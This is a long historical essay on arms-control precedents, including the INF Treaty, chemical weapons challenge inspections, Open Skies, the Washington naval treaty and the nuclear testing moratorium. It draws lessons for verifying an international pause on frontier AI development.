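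Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. They discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons and came close to a deal on intermediate-range missiles. Each side would have none in Europe but could keep 100 warheads elsewhere, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones on American territory. Gorbachev also agreed to leave British and French weapons out of the deal. But he made the whole package depend on limits to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

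Gorbachev had repeatedly changed his mind about linking the missiles to SDI. Maynard Glitman, an American negotiator, told ADST that Gorbachev separated the two issues in 1985, linked them again in January 1986, separated them in February and linked them once more at Reykjavik. Glitman expected Moscow to give way eventually, because holding up a popular agreement over SDI would hurt the Soviets politically.

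On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would sign a separate agreement on the missiles. Soviet scientists had by then persuaded him that SDI was unlikely to work. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev also argued that he had to settle this treaty quickly if he wanted a larger one on long-range weapons while Reagan was in office. Reagan needed a success too. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran that helped fund rebels in Nicaragua, had badly damaged his presidency.

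The agreement then grew to cover missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres, of which the Soviet Union had far more than the United States. George Shultz, Haig's successor, discussed these missiles with the Soviet side in Moscow in April 1987. Gorbachev first offered a freeze, then zero in Europe with 100 elsewhere, and finally zero everywhere. Shultz insisted on equality at each step. Gorbachev also gave up the SS-23, a new missile that fell outside the proposed limits because the Soviet side had tested it only to 400 kilometres. He and his foreign minister made this concession while Akhromeyev was out of the room, and it caused the first real break between Gorbachev and the military.

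In July Gorbachev gave up the last 100 warheads as well, announcing the change in an interview with an Indonesian newspaper. Glitman had been asking his Soviet counterparts how Moscow could seek better relations with Asia while keeping the same kind of missiles there that it was removing from Europe.

### The governments that had asked for zero

The prospect of acceptance nearly split the West German government. Genscher, now foreign minister under Kohl, wanted a "double zero" covering both ranges of missile. Many of Kohl's Christian Democrats opposed it, pointing out that the only land-based nuclear missiles left in the region would have ranges below 500 kilometres and would explode mostly in East or West Germany. The slogan "the shorter the range, the deader the Germans" went round the party. Defence Minister Manfred Wörner warned Kohl that the double zero could weaken the American commitment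 to Europe and make the Warsaw Pact's larger conventional forces count for more.

These arguments were serious, and NATO had used some of them for years. But Kohl's party had publicly accepted the zero option when it seemed unlikely to happen, and now it appeared to be defending nuclear weapons against disarmament. On 15 May 1987, without consulting Genscher or the allies, Kohl suddenly proposed that the talks cover every weapon with a range from zero to 1,000 kilometres. Newspapers disagreed the next day about whether he was for zero or against it. Two days after the proposal, his party lost its absolute majority in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. On 1 June the government accepted the double zero but still excluded West Germany's 72 older Pershing IA missiles, which led to another dispute that summer.

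Thatcher still disliked the zero option, as she had in 1981. In March 1987 she told Kohl that Britain would support it for the longer-range missiles, whatever the consequences, because the West had to keep its word. She would not accept it for the shorter-range ones. In May her government endorsed zero for those too, on condition that other nuclear weapons kept NATO's deterrent viable and that talks on chemical and conventional weapons proceeded. Geiger attributes the reversal mainly to the general election she faced in June. She then demanded new short-range missiles for NATO and a "firebreak" against further nuclear disarmament, which was what Kohl's party feared.

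In the United States, the strongest opposition came from the right. Henry Kissinger and Richard Nixon warned against removing the missiles without cuts in Soviet conventional forces, and the conservative magazine *National Review* called the deal "Reagan's Suicide Pact". The Senate still approved the treaty in May 1988, by 93 votes to 5.

### The terms, the inspections and the end

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all Soviet and American land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers and support facilities. The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988 and gave both sides three years to destroy what they had. The totals below are based on the numbers Gassert and colleagues give for each type.

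| Missiles destroyed | 1,000–5,500 km | 500–1,000 km | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 889 | 957 | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 | 169 | 846 |
| Both | 1,566 | 1,126 | 2,692 |

More than half of the missiles that the Soviet Union destroyed were shorter-range missiles, which Reagan had not mentioned in his 1981 speech. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

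The treaty was narrower than the phrase "zero option" suggests. It did not cover missiles launched from aircraft or ships, and it eliminated only 3 to 4 per cent of existing nuclear arsenals. Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove the nuclear device and guidance system. In 1990 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reported that Pershing II warheads were about to return to Europe as bombs.

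The United States had wanted on-site inspection from early in the talks, although it had never asked for this in strategic negotiations with Moscow and few people thought it was achievable. In March 1987 Soviet negotiators offered inspections anywhere and at any time, which was more than Washington was now willing to accept. The final treaty limited inspections mainly to sites that each side had declared. Inspectors first checked the declared numbers, then watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed. After that they could visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year later. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and near Salt Lake City in Utah. These rights lasted 13 years and had expired by mid-2001.

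In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty by developing a new missile. By then neither side had inspectors on the other's territory under the treaty. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, his government gave six months' notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The alleged violation was the official reason for leaving, but both countries also felt constrained because China, which had never joined, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned.

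### Why the offer succeeded

Weinberger believed that the treaty proved the value of negotiating from strength. The strongest evidence for his view is how much the Pershing II frightened Soviet leaders. A week before Reykjavik, Gorbachev described it to colleagues as "a gun pressed to our temple". Moscow had no reason to make concessions to get the missiles removed until 1983, because before then they might never have arrived.

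But deployment immediately led the Soviet Union to walk out, and there were no talks for more than a year. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had produced the opposite of what Reagan intended. Deployment gave Moscow something to gain from a deal, but it did not make the old leadership willing to seek one.

A change of leadership fits the timing better. Every major Soviet concession came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and most came between October 1986 and July 1987. Soviet military planners had concluded by the mid-1970s that a nuclear war in Europe would cancel out their advantage in conventional forces, but party doctrine kept this view from becoming policy. Gorbachev was able to act on it, and he accepted unequal cuts because he wanted to end an arms race that was ruining the Soviet economy. A leader more like Leonid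 Brezhnev, facing the same missiles, might well have kept refusing.

Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons cannot explain the timing of the treaty, because he held the same views in 1981 as in 1987. He was also less committed to the zero option than Granieri suggests, since he was open to Nitze's compromise until Weinberger attacked it. His attachment to SDI helped to prevent an agreement at Reykjavik. His views mattered most near the end, when Moscow accepted the offer and prominent conservatives urged him not to take the deal. If he had made the offer only for show, he would have had plenty of respectable excuses to withdraw it.

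The protesters failed in their main aim, since the missiles arrived on schedule. They may even have delayed a deal by giving Moscow hope of getting what it wanted without making concessions. But their pressure on Schmidt is a large part of why the zero option was proposed at all, and in 1987 public opinion left Kohl's party isolated when it tried to resist.

The allies' experience comes close to rhetorical entrapment. Thatcher said she supported the first zero because the West had given its word. Genscher's party argued that NATO would lose credibility if it refused what it had demanded for years. In notes for Shultz in April 1987, Glitman warned that rejecting zero for the shorter-range missiles would be politically indefensible without deploying modern ones to match the Soviet ones. But entrapment had no visible effect on Moscow, and it worked on Western governments only after Moscow had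 accepted their proposal.

Gassert and colleagues stress the trust that developed between Reagan and Gorbachev. That trust probably sped up the negotiations, but the editors concede that it would not have emerged unless both sides had an interest in it. The most plausible account is that German politics and Pentagon tactics produced the offer, the new missiles gave it value, and Gorbachev chose to accept it. By then, the Western governments that disliked the result had no good way to refuse it.

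### Why zero was easier to check than a ceiling

A limit of zero was easier to verify, an advantage that few people discussed in 1981. Under the Reykjavik formula, which allowed 100 warheads on each side, an American who saw an SS-20 would have had to work out whether it was a permitted missile or an extra one. With a limit of zero, as Glitman pointed out, a single sighting proves a violation. The parties need fewer inspections and no elaborate system for tracking permitted missiles. A complete ban also stops production and flight testing, so a party that hides a few missiles has trouble keeping them reliable.

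The zero option also simplified the bargaining. Negotiators did not have to decide how many cruise missiles equal one SS-20, or how to divide a quota between Europe and Asia. Equality at zero was easier to defend in public than equality at any other number, even though it required much larger cuts from one side.

Most of this would not carry over to AI. A ban on training runs above a certain amount of compute permits no such runs, but inspectors would have to verify it more like a ceiling than a zero. The chips that could perform a forbidden run also perform permitted ones and serve existing models to customers, so finding them would not prove a violation unless the inspector also knew how their owner had used them. The closest equivalent to the INF rule would be a ban on possessing any computing cluster above a certain size, since an inspector could recognise a violation on sight. That would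 prohibit a great deal of ordinary computing, and developers might still join smaller clusters together.

Destruction is also harder to verify for AI models than for missiles. Inspectors can watch a missile being crushed or burned, but a developer can delete a model in front of them and keep a copy elsewhere. The INF Treaty also dealt with government-owned weapons that had no civilian use and made up a small share of each arsenal. The two sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons in case the agreement failed. Under an AI pause, governments would halt the most advanced part of a commercial industry, although companies could keep using their existing models.

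NATO's way of gaining bargaining power would be especially hard to copy with AI. NATO deployed missiles that sat unused until it traded them away. A government that built more capable AI to have something to trade would create the danger the pause was meant to prevent. Even if its rival then agreed to stop, researchers on both sides would still know how to build such AI.

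## Inspection demands that the other side accepted

American officials backed away from unlimited inspections in the 1987 missile talks. Something similar happened that summer in the talks on banning chemical weapons, where the United States itself had demanded inspections that could not be refused.

### The American draft of 1984

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, but governments could still make and store it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned possession of biological weapons but provided no inspectors to check compliance. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990) describes both as relatively simple treaties. The United States and Britain in particular would not accept a treaty that simple for chemical weapons, partly because chemical weapons had more military value than biological ones.

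On 18 April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a full draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body of about 40 states in Geneva. Its most striking feature was the challenge inspection. If one party suspected another of cheating at a site, international inspectors would go there at short notice, and the suspected state could not refuse them. In the 1999 essay *Still Rudderless*, Smithson calls the idea "nothing short of revolutionary". Until then governments had monitored arms control agreements with their own satellites and spies, and the superpowers had not even carried out routine on-site inspections of each other.

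According to Covington's *A Chemical Weapons Treaty*, the draft promised unimpeded access only to places controlled by the inspected state's government. Covington, the senior chemical officer on the US Joint Staff, thought the popular slogan "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal" went well beyond what Washington had intended. But even this narrower wording would have exposed far more of the Soviet economy than of the American one, because the Soviet government controlled nearly all of its country's industry, while most American chemical plants were private.

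Moscow dismissed the draft immediately. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1987), many analysts had thought the demand was meant to prevent any agreement. Gordon Burck, who worked for the Federation, wrote that some officials had championed the inspection terms, fully confident that the Soviets would refuse them. He did not name these officials, and the Federation was campaigning for a treaty, so his account is weaker evidence than the minutes of Weinberger's remarks on the zero option. The charge is still plausible because the administration was asking Congress to fund new "binary" nerve gas shells, in which two less toxic chemicals mix after firing, and a Soviet refusal would have made the shells easier to justify.

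### Soviet acceptance and American retreat

The Soviet Union accepted inspections in stages. In February 1984, before Bush presented his draft, it agreed that inspectors could continuously watch the destruction of chemical weapons. Under Gorbachev it agreed to let inspectors check that weapons factories were eliminated, and then to inspections of the civilian chemical industry. In February 1987 it agreed to declare all its stocks at the start of the treaty. On 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Geneva conference that his government accepted mandatory challenge inspections without a right of refusal.

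A Soviet negotiator, Nikita Smidovich, explained the terms that October. A party could ask to inspect any facility or location, and the inspectors would arrive within 48 hours. The inspected state could suggest another way to settle the matter, but the requesting state would decide whether it was good enough. The Federation of American Scientists wondered whether Washington could now "accept 'yes' to our own proposal". American military and intelligence officials were already arguing about the issue. They feared that inspectors looking for nerve gas would learn about advanced weapons or intelligence work, and that hostile governments would make frivolous requests for that purpose.

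In August 1990, with Bush now president, a policy review concluded that the United States should limit challenge inspections near certain installations. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *Arms Control* (1991) that American diplomats raised the idea informally with other delegations, who objected that it would create loopholes for violators. The United States never formally presented it to the whole conference.

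In March 1991 the administration outlined a milder version. Inspectors would always get inside the boundary of a suspected site, but the inspected state would have the final say on what they saw there. Britain had a similar plan, which differed mainly in giving the inspected state 48 hours to let the inspectors in, while the United States wanted 168 hours, or a week. In July the two countries, with Australia and Japan, presented a joint proposal based on the American approach.

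Covington defended the proposal but acknowledged that it deliberately favored protecting the inspected state's security. Its loudest critics included two American allies, France and Germany, who wanted more intrusive inspections. China and the non-aligned countries were surprisingly supportive. Some governments complained that a violator could use the delay to remove the evidence.

The retreat was probably not an attempt to wreck the treaty, since in May 1991 Bush had abandoned two other positions that stood in its way. He gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the treaty took effect, and he dropped a plan to keep 2 per cent of the American stockpile until every state capable of making such weapons had joined. He also called for the treaty to be finished by mid-1992.

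In June 1992 the German chairman of the negotiations, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, issued a complete text with his own compromises on the points still in dispute. The United States accepted it a month later, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. In January 1993, 130 countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997.

### How managed access works

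Under a compromise called managed access, inspectors can enter a suspected site, but the host may hide things that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, as long as it tries to show this by other means.

A party to the treaty sends its inspection request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. It must identify the site, say which part of the treaty it thinks the other state has broken, and provide the information behind its suspicion. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member states then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires a three-quarters majority. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision (Tucker, 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The inspection team cannot include citizens of either country.

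*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the detailed timetable. For a site the host has never declared, the following limits run from the team's arrival at an airport or other point of entry.

| Time limit | What must happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host begins recording vehicles that leave the site |
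| 24 hours after arrival | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes a wider one |
| 36 hours after arrival | The host brings the team to the boundary |
| 108 hours after arrival | The host lets the team inside |

The two sides can argue about the boundary for three days, from hour 36 to hour 108. If they still disagree, the host's boundary applies, but it must contain the whole area that the accuser asked to have inspected. Meanwhile, the inspectors can film the exits, keep traffic logs and take air and soil samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They can also inspect departing vehicles, subject to limits on access, but cannot search people or private passenger cars.

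Once the inspectors are inside, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to testing for chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products. It can also have the inspectors choose some of the buildings at random instead of seeing all of them, or in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. The host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that any object or room it withholds has no forbidden purpose. It cannot invoke national security or its constitution to conceal a violation.

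Suppose the suspected building is a hangar that contains a secret aircraft. The host could drape the aircraft and lift a corner of the cover. It could then let the inspectors look around the rest of the hangar and test the floor for nerve agents. The inspectors could check for signs of chemical weapons without learning much about the aircraft. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

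British officials tested this approach at their own government sites. According to Tucker, they concluded that they could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. But trial inspections in Britain and elsewhere used teams of only about ten people, and a large military or industrial site might need many more.

OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reported that no party had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect. Governments had instead asked for specially arranged missions, including some to Syria, Britain and Germany. The OPCW trains inspectors for challenge inspections, but many governments have neglected their own preparations. By the end of May 2025, 51 parties had not said where an inspection team should enter their country, and 107 had given no information about the radio frequencies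 it could use.

Tucker suggests that governments hesitate to request challenge inspections because a request may expose their intelligence sources and the accused state may demand an inspection in return. By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention but had never requested a challenge inspection there. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection in Syria in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes.

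### Open Skies

President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955 was another demand for inspection that Moscow at first refused. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July, he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other photograph their territory from the air.

The idea grew out of a meeting of 11 specialists at Quantico, Virginia, that June. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) recounts that Eisenhower's assistant Nelson Rockefeller convened the group, partly to find ways to exploit the Communist bloc's weaknesses. Eisenhower told British leaders that the United States would lose nothing, because the Soviets already knew where its military installations were. If Moscow accepted the proposal, American planners would learn more about potential nuclear targets. If it refused, it would look like the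 obstacle to peace.

McDonnell thinks Eisenhower would have welcomed Soviet acceptance but made it less likely by the way he presented the proposal. The day before his speech, Eisenhower had lunch with Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister and a friend from the war. Zhukov agreed in principle to mutual inspection of large installations such as airfields and factories. Eisenhower didn't mention overflights to him, then surprised the Soviet delegation by proposing them in public.

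Khrushchev rejected the proposal that evening. He said it would only help both countries' intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. The Soviet Union also had more to lose from the exchange, since its military sites were much less known than American ones, and the offer did not cover the territory of America's NATO allies. The American U-2 spy plane first flew that August and later photographed Soviet territory without permission.

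Bush revived the idea in 1989, when relations with Moscow were much better. In March 1992 members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies, which took effect ten years later. Each party had to accept a quota of unarmed observation flights over its whole territory. The negotiators limited how much detail the cameras could record, and representatives of the host country flew on board. The treaty included many more countries than Eisenhower's plan but, unlike his plan, did not require them to exchange complete military blueprints.

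The United States left the treaty in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia denied violating the treaty and left in December 2021, saying the remaining NATO members had not adequately guaranteed that they would not share information from the flights with the United States. McDonnell treats this history as an example of a failed proposal that prepared the way for a later success, though one that did not last. The connection between the proposal and the treaty is loose, because the treaty came 37 years later and depended on the end of the Cold War.

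### Why governments narrow their own demands

A demand for inspection is easy to support at home while everyone expects the other side to refuse, and officials who run secret sites have little reason to fight it. When Moscow accepted the American proposal for challenge inspections in 1987, these officials had to take seriously that it would also apply to American sites. The timing suggests that much of the argument inside the US government happened after the US made the offer, when it should have happened before.

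The United States still could not easily drop its demand for challenge inspections, which it had called the centrepiece of the treaty and had spent years persuading other countries to accept. In 1990 those countries resisted special limits around sensitive installations, so the United States settled for controlling what inspectors could see. The final treaty allows challenge inspections at any site, declared or undeclared.

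The INF Treaty's narrower inspections show that the principle does not always survive. Only two governments had to agree to that treaty, and both may have been glad to protect their secrets. In the chemical weapons talks, France and Germany kept pressing for stronger inspections even after both superpowers had reason to prefer weaker ones. An American president who demanded access to every Chinese data centre would probably face similar objections from American companies and intelligence agencies, so it would make sense to work out managed access before making the demand.

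### Whether the compromise left too many gaps

The compromise arguably weakened the treaty. The United States had wanted a delay of a week, and the final text shortened it to four and a half days, which is still long enough to remove some kinds of evidence. Congress then weakened the system further. Its 1998 law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, a right that the United States' own draft had denied to other countries.

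Smithson also describes American officials obstructing routine inspections. In one early case they would neither lend inspectors an electrical adapter nor let them buy one. The United States was late in declaring its chemical industry, and some countries, including France and China, threatened to stop inspections of their own until it did.

A party can hide things from inspectors for years, as Syria did. The OPCW (2026) reported that chemical weapons experts from the fallen Assad regime had provided information in August 2025 about a site with undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. Inspectors visited the site in 2026. But no government had ever requested a challenge inspection of Syria, so the case is better evidence of governments' reluctance to use the system than of the limits of managed access.

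The best defence of the compromise is that a stricter treaty might have had fewer members. The United States ratified even this version only four days before it took effect, and China had supported the weaker inspection plan. According to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*, the convention had 193 parties by December 2025, and the OPCW finished destroying all declared stockpiles in 2023. Neither of the earlier treaties on chemical and biological weapons had an inspection system. The destruction of declared weapons is evidence that routine inspections work, but it cannot show that challenge inspections would find hidden weapons.

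The gaps also matter less for large arsenals than for small ones. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that an attacker needed roughly a ton of chemical agent for each square kilometre, and cited French statements that a militarily significant stockpile would be at least about 1,000 tons. A government would struggle to make and store that much without leaving signs that inspectors or foreign intelligence services could find. It could much more easily hide the small amount needed for an assassination or a terrorist attack.

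## Agreed pauses in warship building and nuclear testing

An AI pause would stop developers from making something they do not yet have, whereas the missile and chemical weapons treaties dealt mostly with weapons that governments already owned. The closest precedents are the halt in battleship building between the world wars and the halts in nuclear testing since 1958.

### The naval holiday that Germany refused

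By 1912 Britain and Germany had spent six years competing to build dreadnoughts, large battleships armed mainly with heavy guns. On 18 March Winston Churchill, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister in charge of the British navy), suggested in Parliament that both countries skip a year of construction. If Germany did not build the three battleships it planned for 1913, Britain would drop the five it would otherwise build in response. He repeated the offer of a "naval holiday" in March and October 1913.

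International Churchill Society (2015) treats Churchill's offers as a sincere attempt to stop the arms race and says he also pressed for negotiations in private. He had a financial motive too. He told Parliament that he saw no prospect of avoiding large and continuing increases in naval spending while the rivalry lasted (The Spectator, 1913).

The terms explain much of the German refusal. In his 1912 speech, Churchill also said that Britain should have 16 dreadnoughts for every 10 German ones, and a year without building would have preserved that lead. The conservative *Kreuz-Zeitung* took the offer as proof that Britain couldn't keep up, and called it interference in German sovereignty. Kaiser Wilhelm II sent word that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. German officials also worried that idle shipyards would dismiss skilled workers. A Canadian proposal to supply extra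 battleships complicated the 16-to-10 ratio.

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, sounded more accommodating. According to *A Naval Agreement*, a press article of March 1913, he had said that Germany would willingly consider a reasonable British proposal. But the Auckland Star's *Limiting the Fleets* (1913) described German press comment on the holiday as generally unfavourable. British diplomats also had doubts, because they suspected Germany wanted a naval understanding in order to separate Britain from France and Russia.

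Churchill never drafted an agreement for his proposed holiday in battleship building. In August 1913 a member of Parliament asked whether he would redefine the offer to meet difficulties raised in *Nauticus*, a semi-official German naval publication. Churchill replied that he had nothing to add to his March statement, according to Hansard (1913), the official record of Parliament. Another member had already pointed to a way around the holiday, which would not have restricted aircraft. When newspapers reported that Germany would spend an extra £4 million on military aircraft, he called this a swift answer to Churchill's proposal. Hansard records that Churchill asked whether the member really supposed that Germany had drawn up the plan since the speech.

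### The Washington treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began another race to build battleships. On 12 November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised delegates at a conference in Washington by proposing in his opening speech that nobody start a new capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) for ten years. He also proposed scrapping 30 American, 19 British and 17 Japanese ships, which he identified, with a combined weight of almost 1.9 million tons.

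Hughes's offer was much more serious than Churchill's. He named the ships each side would give up, and half of the American ones were still under construction and had already cost more than $300 million. But Congress had become reluctant to pay for finishing them, so some of the ships Hughes offered to give up might never have been finished anyway.

Japan asked for a fleet 70 per cent as large as the American one. Hughes offered 60 per cent, knowing from decoded Japanese telegrams that Tokyo would settle for it. Japan accepted in return for a promise by the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan also refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list. To keep the balance, the agreement let the United States finish two more ships and Britain build two new ones, despite the ten-year halt.

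The five main naval powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. It set these limits on the total tonnage of each fleet.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty had no inspectors. Parties told each other when they began a ship and how much it would weigh. A false report about the number of ships would have been hard to sustain, because a battleship was about 200 metres long, took around three years to build and could be built in only a few yards. Legislatures also voted the money for it, and foreign naval attachés could watch its construction. The response window, the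 time a party has to act on a rival's breakout before it becomes decisive, was therefore measured in years.

### Competition in cruisers and carriers

Britain, the United States and Japan began no battleships until 1937, apart from the two new ships Britain had been promised. Their navies turned instead to cruisers, which are smaller and faster. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. Few existing cruisers were that large, but navies soon treated the maximum as the standard and began a new race to build them.

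Britain, the United States and Japan tried to limit cruisers at Geneva in 1927 and failed. The British wanted many small cruisers to protect trade routes, while the Americans wanted fewer but larger ones that could cross the Pacific. In London in 1930 the three governments agreed to limit heavy cruisers to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. They also extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936. Builders then turned to big cruisers with 6-inch guns, which counted as light ones. Observers could easily count these ships but could not check their weight, and Japan's *Mogami* class weighed more than Japan declared. Each *Mogami* carried fifteen 6-inch guns, which Japan later replaced with 8-inch guns.

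The treaty even helped supply the battleship's successor. It let the United States and Japan each convert two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, and carriers decided more of the Pacific war than battleships did. The negotiators had considered carriers and limited them too, but they spent most of their effort on battleships, which were the most important ships in 1922 but had become much less important by 1942.

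Japanese naval officers had resented the 60 per cent ratio from the start. By 1934 Japan had occupied Manchuria, left the League of Nations and begun demanding equality at sea. On 29 December 1934 it gave the two years' notice required to end the treaty. The limits lapsed on 31 December 1936, and Britain laid down two battleships the next day. The *Yamato*, which Japan began later in 1937, was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

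Finke considers the treaty relatively successful, and would therefore omit a withdrawal clause from an AI agreement if no outside state could develop frontier AI. The treaty did not let any member leave before the end of 1936, which probably helped keep Japan in it for 14 years. But the fixed date also let every navy prepare for the treaty's end. British designers had finished their designs for new ships before construction could legally begin.

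### From Nehru's standstill to an unwritten moratorium

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. According to Wheeler (2006), in *International Security Negotiations*, it was twice as powerful as expected, and its fallout reached 236 Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. A month later the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear explosions. He said the standstill need not wait for an agreement to stop making and storing the weapons.

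Nehru had separated testing from the rest of disarmament, which the great powers were slow to do. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) notes that the Soviet Union was the first great power to propose a test ban, in its disarmament plan of May 1955. The plan included an international commission to supervise the ban, but over the next year or so Moscow came to deny that checking a test ban needed any special machinery.

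The pause in nuclear testing grew out of the Soviet halt of March 1958. McDonnell recounts that Eisenhower went ahead with a planned American test series in the Pacific and enlarged it because he thought he might announce a pause afterwards. His advisers argued until the last day about the effect of a pause. Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, said it would put the United States at a military disadvantage, while James Killian, the president's science adviser, thought it would help because the country was ahead. On 22 August Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same.

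Both countries tested as fast as they could before the pause. By Wheeler's count, the United States carried out 37 explosions in Nevada in less than two months. The Soviet Union carried out 17 in September and October, then two more on 1 and 3 November, after the pause should have started. Eisenhower, who said there had been "more testing than thinking", took no action in response.

The pause in nuclear testing rested on public statements by the American, British and Soviet governments, with no signed agreement, while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Eisenhower first committed to one year without tests, then extended this to the end of 1959. After that, he said the United States was free to test but would continue to abstain. The Soviet Union said it would not test as long as the Western powers did not.

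### How the moratorium collapsed

The plan for a permanent ban depended on seismographs, which record vibrations in the ground. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs had designed a network of monitoring stations that they expected to detect underground explosions as small as five kilotons (equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT). Data from the last American tests before the pause indicated that the network would be less sensitive than that. In January 1959, Killian told Eisenhower that the threshold for telling an explosion from an earthquake was closer to 20 kilotons, which is more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

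American negotiators therefore needed more stations or more visits to suspicious sites, and Moscow resisted both. In April 1959 Eisenhower offered to ban only atmospheric tests, which were easier to detect. Khrushchev called this "deceptive to the world" and offered a small annual quota of inspections instead. That autumn Eisenhower proposed technical talks, assuming that Moscow would turn them down and give him an excuse to seek a narrower ban. Moscow accepted, but the talks failed because the Soviet scientists had instructions to dispute any evidence that intrusive inspections were needed.

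The negotiators came closest to a deal in early 1960. Eisenhower proposed to ban all tests that seismographs could reliably detect, and Khrushchev said he would agree if both sides also stopped smaller tests for four or five years without inspection. Eisenhower would accept only two years. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, a planned summit in Paris broke down, and the negotiators achieved little more that year. France, which had not joined the pause, had begun testing in February.

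The United States had no evidence that Moscow was cheating. In April 1961 its intelligence agencies thought Soviet tests unlikely, because exposure would damage Moscow politically. But officials grew more worried about secret tests as the pause went on, because each one would add to a Soviet advantage they could not measure. The United States had itself at least strained the spirit of the moratorium when Eisenhower secretly approved experiments with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT.

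At a summit in Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev threatened Western access to Berlin and insisted on no more than three inspections a year. President Kennedy then looked for a way to leave the test-ban negotiations "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible". The next month McNamara advised him to prepare for new tests. On 30 August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. The United States resumed testing underground on 15 September with a hastily assembled series of little scientific use. In October the Soviet Union detonated the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons.

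McDonnell blames the collapse of the pause mostly on the discovery that cheating would be easier to hide than scientists had thought. That explains why the United States lost faith in the pause, but the Soviet Union ended it. Soviet leaders were in a confrontation over Berlin, had large bombs to test and could complain that France was testing while its allies negotiated. Better seismographs might have saved the treaty negotiations, but they would not have given Khrushchev a reason to hold off testing.

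The pause lasted two years and ten months. The difference in readiness also mattered, because a government can prepare for new tests during a pause without observers seeing anything until the explosions begin.

### The partial ban of 1963

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both superpowers wanted an agreement, but they still disagreed about inspections. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven a year and the Soviet Union was offering three. In July, American, British and Soviet negotiators took ten days to agree on a treaty that required no inspections. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each party could detect from outside the others' territory. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border.

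The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it is still in force. It greatly reduced fallout, which most of the public had feared, but did much less to slow weapons development. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, points out that the nuclear powers continued to develop new weapons by testing underground. About three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 were underground. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

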